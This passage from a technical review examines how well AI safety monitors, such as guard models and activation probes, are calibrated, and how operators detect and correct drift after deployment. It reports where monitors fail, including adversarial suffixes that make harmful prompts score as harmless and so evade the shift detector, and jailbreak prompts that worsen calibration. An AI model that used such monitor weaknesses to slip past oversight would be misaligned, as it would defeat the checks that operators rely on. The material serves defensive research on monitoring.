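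The error can differ between scores. Suppose a monitor correctly gives 10,000 messages a probability of 0.02, so 200 are harmful. The operator then adds the first section's rule against teaching ciphers, and 300 of the other 9,800 messages are cipher lessons. The harm rate at 0.02 is now 5%. At 0.9, where most messages are requests for weapons, the rate may not change, in which case no single offset would correct both scores.

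Replacing the labeller can have the same effect as rewriting the policy. Bakker and Louizos took their safety labels from a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. If a developer switched to a stricter one, the meaning of "unsafe" would change even if the written policy did not. Events outside the service can also change how dangerous a request is. Kramár and colleagues classify as harmless a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. Explaining the flaw would have been far more dangerous while most servers still had it.

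An operator usually knows the date of a policy change and can prepare for it. The stored calibration set still represents the traffic, so reviewers can relabel it under the new policy, starting with the messages that the new rule might affect. A map fitted to the new labels would replace a probability of 0.02 with 0.05. It would still give cipher lessons the same probability as harmless messages with the same monitor score. Separating them requires retraining the monitor.

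### Calibrating within many groups

Developers can prepare for some changes in the mix of inputs without knowing which will happen. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, propose a stricter standard than ordinary calibration. The developer chooses a collection of groups, such as English messages, translated messages, long prompts and prompts containing code. Groups may overlap. The monitor is multicalibrated if, for every group g and every output p,

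P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in g) = p,

up to a small margin of error. The monitor that outputs 0.5 for both English and translated messages fails this test, although it is calibrated overall.

A simplified version of their training method works like this.

1. Look for a group and an output p where the harm rate q differs from p by more than the allowed margin.
2. Change the output from p to q for the messages in that group.
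3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The process has to end because each change lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. A change that affects a fraction m of the messages lowers the score by m(p − q)². In the two-group example, the probability for English messages goes from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability for translated ones goes from 0.5 to 0.2. Each change lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, so together they take it from 0.25 to 0.16.

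If a monitor is calibrated within each of several separate groups, it stays calibrated overall when the groups' proportions change. Among cases to which the monitor assigns probability p, the overall harm rate is a weighted average of the groups' harm rates. Each of those rates equals p because the monitor is calibrated within each group, so the average is also p, whatever the weights.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Adaptability*, extend this idea to changes that are not simply new proportions of named groups. Let r(x) be the number of times more common an input x is in deployment than in the labelled data. Under covariate shift, the true harm rate in deployment minus the monitor's average output equals

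the average of r(X) × (Y − f(X)) over the labelled distribution.

In the two-group example, r is 0.2 for English messages and 1.8 for translated ones. For the original monitor, the average of r(Y − f(X)) is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, which is the gap between 0.26 and 0.5. After calibration within the groups, Y − f(X) averages zero in each group, so the gap disappears for any r that is constant within groups.

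Kim and colleagues prove that the gap stays small whenever the functions used for multicalibration can approximate r well. The monitor's average output on unlabelled deployment traffic is then almost as accurate an estimate as the developer could get by importance weighting, which means reweighting the labelled data for that particular deployment after it has begun. With multicalibration, the developer doesn't have to know the deployment mix in advance. The theorem covers averages, such as the total amount of harmful traffic. A claim about the messages scored 0.9 holds only if the errors cancel among those messages.

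Multicalibration protects only against differences that the chosen groups capture. If a single "translated" group covers ten languages with different harm rates, a change in the mix of languages can still miscalibrate the monitor. The labelled data must also include every kind of input for which calibration matters. A developer with no labelled long prompts can't calibrate for them, and nobody could have defined a group for the unforeseen failures in MOOD.

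Checking many groups can also require too many labels. By the earlier formula, it takes about 380 labelled messages to estimate a harm rate of 1% to within one percentage point. With 20 separate groups and ten levels of output, that comes to 76,000 labels. Overlapping groups can share labels, and the theoretical requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but rare groups still require many labels. When there are too many groups to check one at a time, finding the one with the largest error can itself be a hard learning problem.

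The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the policy or the monitored model. A new policy changes Y. An update to the monitored model changes the activations, so the same probe weights give a different f for the same text, and the developer has to check every group again.

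## How well calibrated are the monitors that have been tested?

Liu and colleagues first posted an early systematic study of calibration in guard models in October 2024. They tested nine models on 12 public datasets. Seven contain prompts, four contain responses, and one contains jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and the responses to them. They measured ECE on the predicted label, using 15 equal-width bins. The table shows each model's average ECE in percent. The middle column, calculated from their figures for each dataset, leaves out two datasets that contain only harmful prompts.

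| Guard model | Prompts, seven datasets | Prompts, five mixed datasets | Responses, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 |
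| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE over the seven prompt datasets, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor, and every average in the table is above 10%.

Most of the models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their predictions a confidence above 0.9 on WildGuardMix, one of the prompt datasets. Llama Guard flagged only 2.4% of its safe prompts but missed 61% of the unsafe ones, so about a third of the prompts it classified as safe were unsafe. The two Aegis models and MD-Judge were not overconfident in this way.

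### Test sets with only harmful prompts

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompt set contain no safe prompts, so a monitor tested on either can have an ECE of zero for the probability of harm only if it gives every prompt a probability of 1. The calibrated monitor in the first section's table gives a probability of 0.01 to 8 of its 84 harmful messages, 0.10 to 10, 0.50 to 30 and 0.90 to 36. Tested on those 84 messages alone, it would have an ECE of 42% for the probability of harm and about 34% by the top-label measure that Liu and colleagues used.

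WildGuard's lead comes largely from these two datasets. Its ECE was 4.4% and 6.3% on them, but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On the five mixed datasets, Aegis Permissive had the lowest average ECE, and the averages of all six models were within about five percentage points of each other.

### Jailbreaks and responses from different models

Expected calibration error (ECE) was much larger on jailbreak prompts, ranging from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard. On the responses to those prompts, it ranged from 12.1% to 30.8%.

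WildGuard classified the jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that are flagged. An F1 that high means at most 13.4% of its predictions were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong predictions, because confidence never exceeds 1. At least 21 of the 35 points of ECE must therefore come from bins where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. Most of its calibration error on jailbreaks was underconfidence, and a temperature above 1 would make that part worse by lowering confidence further.

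Calibration also depended on which language model wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on 69 responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on 45 responses from Solar. With so few responses, chance contributes to both figures. If 45 responses were spread evenly over the bins between 0.5 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of around 12%. That is too little to explain 49.4%, but it could explain many of the smaller differences between groups.

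All nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0% on responses from GPT-4. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's clear refusals, which are easy to classify. A low ECE may therefore mean only that the test cases were easy.

### Recalibration without matching labels

Liu and colleagues also tried to recalibrate each model by fitting a temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applying it to the other datasets. For prompts, this lowered Llama Guard's average ECE only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For responses, it lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine models by 0.5 to 3.3 points, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

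Labels from the target dataset helped more. With 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, temperature scaling lowered Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature from XSTest. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the many harmful prompts that Llama Guard missed, because temperature scaling cannot move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. Platt scaling can, because it includes an offset, but the study did not test it.

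Two other methods need no labeled data. One of them, contextual calibration, gives the guard model an empty input, here a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. If the results are rescaled to add up to 1, contextual calibration multiplies WildGuard's odds of harm by 99.5/0.5, or 199, for every prompt, so a 0.01 probability of harm becomes 0.67.

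Multiplying the odds this way has the same form as the base-rate correction, but a guard model's output for an empty prompt contains no information about how common harm is. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two sets of harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe.

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works well for prompts, since it lowered the average calibration error across seven datasets for five of the six models. On the five mixed datasets, however, it lowered the average error for only two models, Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive. For responses it also helped only those two, and it raised MD-Judge's average error from 11.4% to 33.3%.

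Batch calibration divides each label's probability by its average over a batch of unlabelled messages. This assumes that an unbiased monitor would give both labels the same average probability, which is reasonable only if about half the batch is harmful. Batch calibration lowered MD-Judge's ECE from 9.4% to 8.3% on a dataset with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, but raised it from 7.7% to 22.9% on the WildGuardMix responses, of which 17% are unsafe.

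Live traffic is even less balanced. The calibrated monitor in the first section's table has an average output of 0.084, so batch calibration would multiply its odds of harm by 0.916/0.084, or about 11. A correct probability of 0.01 would become 0.10, and a correct probability of 0.10 would become 0.55.

### General-purpose models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares guard models with general-purpose language models on the same items. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, and roughly half the items are harmful. The general-purpose models answered (A) to flag the content or (B) not to flag it. Hu took their confidence from the probabilities of the two option tokens and also asked the models to rate it from 1 to 10. The table gives accuracy and top-label ECE in percent.

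| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7 | 16.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5 | 19.5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5 | 19.7 | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 18.9 |

All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE much more than it did in Liu and colleagues' study, probably in part because the calibration data matched the test data. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. An operator whose traffic differs from the calibration set shouldn't expect the same improvement.

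The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.62. A correction that large is appropriate for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items and was right little more than half the time. Scaling made its probabilities more accurate mainly by moving them close to 0.5, so they are still of little use for identifying harmful items.

A monitor with a low ECE can still miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest ECE before scaling, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

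The models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than their token probabilities in all six cases. But it was worse at identifying which decisions were likely to be wrong, so an operator choosing cases for human review would do better to use token probabilities. Sending the half of the items with the least confident token probabilities to reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B.

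The wording of the prompt can also change a monitor's error rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B's miss rate for immoral actions in one dataset fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A calibration map fitted with one prompt may therefore be badly wrong after a small change to the prompt.

Hu tested four guard models on six of the seven datasets. The last column, calculated from the average error rates, shows how much a flag multiplies the odds of harm.

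| Monitor | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | 13 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 6.8 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 4.5 |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% | 2.5 |

The guard models had a lower ECE than the general-purpose models on average. That may be partly because the WildGuard and Aegis models were trained on data that overlaps with the datasets of the same names. Without those datasets, the guard models' average ECE is 13%. These figures are also averages over sets of about 200 items, so sampling noise could account for a few percentage points.

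The two guard models with the lowest ECE have the least informative flags. On balanced data, a flag from Llama Guard 3 is right 93% of the time and a flag from Aegis 82%. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful and the error rates stay the same, these figures fall to 1.3% and 0.4%. An operator choosing between these two models by ECE would pick Aegis, which produces about three times as many false alarms for each harmful message it catches.

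### Newer guard models and unfinished responses

The guard models in both studies date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Huang and colleagues compared several newer ones with their own monitor, ProbGuard, which estimates the chance that a partly written response will turn out unsafe. ProbGuard uses the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step instead of only the token the model chose.

The "calibration" target in this study is the fraction of 16 sampled endings that the researchers' own judge model, CalibEval, classified as unsafe, rather than a human label. They compared this fraction with each monitor's output after the first ten tokens, using three language models and three sets of prompts. The table gives the lowest and highest ECE across the nine combinations.

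| Monitor | ECE against the sampled endings |
|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.7% to 9.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, version for partial responses | 0.9% to 31.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.8% to 26.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 10.0% to 36.1% |
| XGuard | 20.6% to 51.4% |
| PolyGuard | 46.7% to 75.8% |
| Linear probe | 45.1% to 69.1% |
| Confidence stated in words | 5.4% to 37.5% |

ProbGuard had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, ShieldHead, a classifier that reads the language model's last layer, had 9.4% against ProbGuard's 9.9%. (Huang and colleagues claim the best calibration in all nine, which is true only of their Brier scores.)

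The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was the only monitor trained to predict this target. Most of the guard models learned to judge text that already exists. If a response begins harmlessly and becomes dangerous later, a guard model may correctly label the first ten tokens safe and still be scored as wrong here. The high figures therefore don't show that these models are badly calibrated on complete responses.

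An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests another reason for the large errors. They replaced responses with a single space and asked guard models whether the blank response was safe. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the prompt was safe but only 16% when it was unsafe. A guard model that relies so heavily on the prompt would overestimate the risk when a language model is about to refuse a harmful request.

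The target also has errors. A target based on 16 endings typically differed by about 0.07 from one based on 128. Squaring that gives 0.005, about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014 in the same setting. CalibEval also marked 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe when tested against a dataset's labels. If it made this mistake equally often on all safe responses, a partial response that could never become harmful would have an average target of about 0.06. Clear refusals are probably easier to judge, so the error may be smaller for them.

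### Probes

In a post on their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes were poorly calibrated, consistently giving lower probabilities than the labels warranted. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes.

A probe that underestimates risk on a balanced test set can overestimate it in deployment if high-stakes conversations are rarer there. Suppose that all of a probe's log-odds are too low by 1 on a balanced set. The base-rate correction implies that its probabilities would be right for traffic in which 27% of conversations are high-stakes, and too high if the share were smaller.

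McKenzie and colleagues consider the poor calibration acceptable for a filter but say it would need correction before the probe's output informed decisions that affect users. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

Pona and colleagues say safety probes are "known to be miscalibrated", but their evidence is the same study by McKenzie and colleagues. They also describe a conversation in which a user asked how to damage someone's car and the assistant explained how to puncture the tyres. Their probe gave the conversation an almost zero probability of being high-stakes. A system that forwards only the cases closest to the probe's median score did not send it for a second check.

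The language model used for second checks also made confident mistakes. It gave a probability of almost 1 that a routine radiology report labeled low-stakes was high-stakes, while the probe had correctly scored the report at 0.05. These two cases show that confident errors occur, but not how often.

Liu and colleagues urged developers to report calibration whenever they release a guard model, but the developers' studies discussed in earlier sections emphasise other measures. Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini gives error rates at a fixed threshold, and Anthropic, in its study of Constitutional Classifiers++, adjusts the threshold to reach a target refusal rate. An operator can't work out from either figure how often a message scored at 0.9 is harmful. Hu's release includes every model's decision and confidence for each item, so anyone with those data can calculate calibration for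 the probability of harm instead of for the predicted label.

### Disputed labels

All these measurements rely on one set of labels being correct, although careful judges often disagree about what is harmful. Hu checked the labels in *Safety-Flag* by having two language models relabel 150 items. The models mostly agreed with the original labels, but on the 25 items from the Aegis dataset, one disagreed with about four labels and the other with about five, even though the two models nearly always agreed with each other. If that many labels are wrong, a monitor that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time could appear to be right only 80% to 85% of the time.

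The choice of judge can change the base rate. Huang and colleagues compared several language models' judgments with the labels of a dataset of 1,000 responses, half of them labeled unsafe. GPT-5 judged nearly all the responses labeled unsafe to be unsafe, but also 41% of those labeled safe, or about 70% of the dataset in total. A monitor calibrated to the dataset's labels would therefore give probabilities about 20 percentage points too low on average by GPT-5's standard.

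Removing ambiguous cases makes labels more reliable but the test less realistic. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, then discarded conversations that it rated 4 to 7 or was not confident about. Human annotators agreed with the remaining labels 87% of the time, although they agreed with each other only 78% of the time. Live traffic includes ambiguous conversations, for which a probability near 0.5 is most likely to be appropriate. The filtered test sets can't show whether the probes assign appropriate probabilities to those conversations.

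### From benchmarks to live traffic

ToxicChat, one of Liu and colleagues' prompt datasets, is closer to live traffic than most because it contains real prompts from users of an online chatbot. Of its 2,853 prompts, 362 (about 13%) are toxic. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% on this set, slightly below its average of 16.1% for prompts. It flagged half of the toxic prompts and 5% of the others.

It therefore flagged about 306 prompts, of which 181 (59%) were toxic. To be calibrated, its probabilities on flagged prompts would have to average 0.59. If they averaged 0.94, the 35-point error would add less than four points to its ECE, because it flagged only 11% of the prompts.

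A benchmark can also identify the best monitor for rare harm without showing whether that monitor is worth using. Hu calculated which of the six general-purpose models would be cheapest to use at different base rates, with each model flagging an item whenever it considered harm more likely than not. If 1% of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of the six, even when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Using Hu's error rates, its average loss per message is

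0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.541 = 0.151,

where a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. Never flagging anything would give a loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. At that base rate, the operator would do better to switch off the best of the six models than to use it at a threshold of 0.5 on its uncorrected probabilities.

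## What can be done after deployment, when few or no labels arrive?

After deployment, an operator can easily log every message and its score, but someone has to read a message to label it. Most traffic therefore stays unlabelled, and the operator has to decide what to conclude from it.

### What unlabelled traffic can't show

Suppose the earlier monitor, which outputs only 0.9 and 0.1, gives each output to one kind of message. It is calibrated on a balanced test set with equal numbers of the two kinds, but in deployment only 18% of messages get 0.9. Two types of shift could have caused this change.

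| | If the base rate changed | If only the mix of inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm where the monitor reports 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| True rate where it reports 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Harmful share of all traffic | 10% | 24.4% |

The monitor is badly wrong in the first case and still calibrated in the second, but the messages and scores are the same in both. Anything the operator computes from unlabelled traffic depends only on the messages, so it is the same in both cases, however much traffic there is. A test that correctly passes the monitor as calibrated 95% of the time in the second case will wrongly pass it 95% of the time in the first.

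An operator therefore needs an assumption about the shift to justify a probability from unlabelled data, though the data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. If only the base rate had changed, the share of messages scored 0.9 would be between 10% (if all messages were harmless) and 90% (if all were harmful), so a share of 5% would rule that explanation out. A share of 18% is consistent with both explanations, and the operator would need labels to distinguish between them.

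### Detecting a change in the scores

Operators can still check whether the traffic has changed. A common method compares recent scores with a stored reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x,

where F(x) is the fraction of scores at or below x. Take the calibrated monitor in the first section's table as the reference, with 80% of messages at 0.01, 10% at 0.10, 6% at 0.50 and 4% at 0.90. Suppose the latest 100 messages split 70, 12, 8 and 10. The fraction at or below 0.01 has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, the fraction at or below 0.10 from 0.90 to 0.82, and the fraction at or below 0.50 from 0.96 to 0.90. The largest gap is 0.10, so D = 0.10.

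A gap of 0.10 is 2.5 standard errors for a single window of 100 messages. But an operator who recomputes D after every message will sooner or later see a gap that large by chance. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets the alarm threshold by simulation. The detector runs on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, the largest D in each stream is recorded, and the threshold is the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

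Leong tested this detector on four safety classifiers: two small fine-tuned text classifiers and two guard models. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, public jailbreaks, or prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. A stream counted as a detection if the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a paired stream with no change. Of 800 streams, 86.8% met this criterion. With a window of 100 messages, the alarm came an average of 39.7 messages after the change. The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts.

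These streams changed abruptly from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A good monitor gives harmful prompts higher scores, so an alarm here may show only that the monitor is working. Leong notes that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy.

The detector did much worse when the monitor failed. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes made one classifier score them as safe. The detector missed the change in that classifier's scores in 38 of 40 streams, because the attacks now scored like harmless prompts. (Truncation had removed the suffix from four of the 22, so the attack was not even at full strength.)

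A change in the mix of inputs can also go undetected. In the earlier example of English and translated messages, the monitor gives both kinds 0.5. If the translated share rises from 50% to 90%, D stays at zero while the true rate falls from 0.5 to 0.26. Comparing activations instead of scores can reveal such a change. Leong also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether recent activations resemble each other more than they resemble the reference activations. It detected the change in all 120 streams tested, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 10% for the four classifiers. But it shows only that the inputs look different, which does not necessarily mean the probabilities are wrong.

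Rare attacks are hard to detect with either comparison. If a fraction m of traffic changes, the true gap between the two score distributions can't exceed m. For attacks that make up 0.3% of traffic, the gap is at most 0.003, and even a single test against a perfectly known reference needs about 200,000 messages before chance gaps become that small. In Leong's simulations with one classifier, a fifth of the traffic had to change before the KS detector raised an alarm in 80% of streams. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of traffic after about 930 messages. However, on more varied harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate differed greatly between two runs of the same test, reaching 100% in one, and Leong draws no conclusion about its reliability there.

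Harmless variety in prompts can also trigger the KS detector. Leong mixed ordinary prompts with assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, and scored them with one classifier. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold on real traffic and treat an alarm as a reason to start labelling.

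### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can reuse the old labels through importance weighting. The weight of a labelled message is its density ratio r(x), the number of times more common such an input is in deployment than in the labelled data. The estimated rate of harm among messages with a given score is

Σ r_i·y_i / Σ r_i,

summed over the labelled messages with that score.

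In the example of English and translated messages, suppose the operator has 50 labelled messages of each kind at 0.5, of which 40 English and 10 translated ones are harmful. With the earlier weights of 0.2 for English and 1.8 for translated messages, the estimate is

(0.2 × 40 + 1.8 × 10) / (0.2 × 50 + 1.8 × 50) = 0.26,

which is the correct rate, without a single new label.

The same weights can go into the training loss, an approach Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000. A misspecified model fitted this way converges to the closest model for the deployment mix instead of the training mix. If the model is correctly specified, the weights only add noise.

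Unequal weights make the labels less informative. The effective sample size, (Σ r_i)² / Σ r_i², is a common measure of how much information remains. Here it is 61, so the 100 labels are about as informative as 61 labels from deployment. No finite weight can represent a kind of input that never occurs in the labelled data.

The operator has to estimate r, usually by training a second classifier to tell deployed inputs from labelled ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the odds that an input is a deployed one equal r(x). This classifier is often a logistic regression on activations, so it can be overconfident in the same way as a probe with too many weights for its training data. If it separates the two sets perfectly, it gives every labelled input odds near zero.

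This happened to three of Leong's four classifiers. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, and nearly every labelled input received a weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights. They also give the largest possible effective sample size, 300 for 300 labelled inputs, so an operator checking that number would see the same value as if there were no shift.

To test whether the separation was real, Leong randomly split one classifier's unshifted inputs into groups of 300 and 200 and trained the same kind of logistic regression to tell them apart. It was right 94% of the time on its training data, even though the groups differed only by chance, and its AUROC on held-out inputs was 0.53. For the two guard models, compressing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios prevented the collapse. The collapse returned for one model at 64 dimensions and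 for both at 128.

### A coverage rate instead of a probability

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels for each message rather than a probability. The set can be {harmful}, {harmless}, both or neither, and the method guarantees how often it contains the true label. The split version uses a calibration set of n labelled messages.

1. For each labelled message, compute 1 minus the probability that the monitor gave to the true label. Call this the message's misfit.
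2. Sort the misfits. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new message, include every label whose misfit would be at or below the cut-off.

With 99 labelled messages, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. If it is 0.7, the set includes "harmful" when the monitor's probability is at least 0.3 and "harmless" when it is at most 0.7. Messages between 0.3 and 0.7 get both labels, and an operator could send them to a second check.

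The guarantee requires the new message and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 messages is equally likely. The new message's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on the link function or on the monitor being calibrated. A poor monitor's sets still have the guaranteed coverage, but more of them contain both labels.

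Coverage is an average over all messages, so it guarantees little about harmful messages when they are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, always answering {harmless} gives 99.9% coverage. An operator can instead compute a separate cut-off for each class from that class's labelled messages. This requires at least nine labelled harmful messages for 90% coverage of the harmful class and 99 for 99% coverage. Coverage within each class also holds when only the base rate changes, because the distribution of messages within each class stays the same.

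Even when coverage holds in each class, a particular set can be correct much less often than the coverage rate. Suppose a monitor assigns the set {harmful} to 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones, and {harmless} to the rest. Coverage is 90% in both classes. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than one in 100 of the {harmful} sets are correct.

When the mix of inputs changes, the messages are no longer exchangeable. Leong adapts a weighted version that Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019. It weights each labelled message's misfit in proportion to the message's density ratio, and it gives the new message a weight too. The cut-off is the smallest misfit at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. This restores the guarantee if the operator knows the ratios exactly. Leong estimates them and also fixes the new message's weight at 1, so the guarantee does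 not strictly apply to Leong's results.

Here is the coverage that Leong measured when the traffic changed to paraphrased harmful prompts. The target was 90%.

| Classifier | Before the change | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation, fine-tuned | 88% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

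The weights helped only the classifier for which they had not collapsed. With 32 dimensions, coverage on public jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this repair on any other kind of shift.

The test also involved a more severe change than covariate shift. All the labelled messages were harmless and all the new ones were labelled "harmful", so the calibration data could not be used to measure the monitors' errors on harmful prompts. Raising the cut-off can only add labels to prediction sets, so much of the recovered coverage may come from sets that contain both labels and therefore don't classify the message, but Leong did not count these sets.

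### Certifying a threshold's error rate

If an operator uses the monitor only to block messages, a guarantee that its error rate stays below a set limit may be enough. Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues that Pona and colleagues use, runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold. The test starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and the threshold passes if labelled data make that hypothesis implausible.

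Suppose the operator wants at most 1% false alarms and has 1,000 labelled harmless messages. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of four or fewer false alarms would be 2.9%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 6.6%. To keep the risk of passing a threshold with too high a false alarm rate to at most 5%, the operator passes a threshold only if it flags at most four of the 1,000. The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the one that flags the fewest messages, and stops at the first failure.

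| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | passes |
| 0.95 | 2 | passes |
| 0.90 | 4 | passes |
| 0.80 | 9 | fails, testing stops |

The operator can use 0.90. Testing several thresholds doesn't raise the overall risk above 5%, because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one tested passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The certificate requires the labelled messages to be independent draws from the distribution the monitor will face. A certified false-alarm rate remains valid when the base rate changes, as long as harmless messages look the same. The guarantee no longer holds if new kinds of harmless message appear, and it never establishes what a score of 0.9 means.

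Pona and colleagues apply the test to a two-stage monitor made up of a probe and a language model that takes more compute to run. They train a second probe to predict how much more probability the language model would give to the correct label than the first probe does. The monitor sends a message to the language model if this predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, and Learn-then-Test certifies either the share of messages sent to the language model or the accuracy of the whole system.

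Certifying the share of messages sent needs no harm labels, because whether a message is sent depends only on the message. An operator could therefore renew that certificate on live traffic at any time, but certifying accuracy does need labels. In 500 random splits of the data, with a target of 80% accuracy and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the certified system missed the target in 5.6% of splits. When the threshold was chosen by its observed error, without a test, the system missed the target in 43.6% of splits.

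The test achieved this partly by returning no threshold in 34% of splits. In the other splits, the system sent 45% of messages to the language model, compared with 21% without the test. Each split divided a single pool of examples at random, so the calibration and evaluation data came from the same distribution. The results confirm the guarantee under that assumption but don't show how well it would hold after a shift.

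### Guarantees on unfamiliar inputs

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did test such guarantees on robots after a shift, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained a probe on the activations of models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The probe computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score predicts that the robot is about to fail. A false alarm is an alarm during an attempt that succeeds.

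Two methods set the alarm threshold. The conformal baseline takes the highest score from each successful calibration attempt and chooses a threshold from those scores, as in split conformal prediction. Learn-then-Test certifies that a threshold keeps false alarms within a limit and catches at least a minimum share of failures in time. The table covers 14 runs on simulated tasks, some seen in training and some not. The Learn-then-Test figures include only the runs in which it certified a threshold.

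| False-alarm target | Method | Runs with a threshold | Average rate, seen tasks | Average rate, unseen tasks | Target met, seen | Target met, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Conformal | 14 | 19.2% | 37.2% | 57% | 21% |
| | Learn-then-Test | 7 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 100% | 71% |
| 30% | Conformal | 14 | 28.6% | 56.9% | 57% | 0% |
| | Learn-then-Test | 7 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 100% | 86% |
| 50% | Conformal | 14 | 46.1% | 79.2% | 71% | 0% |
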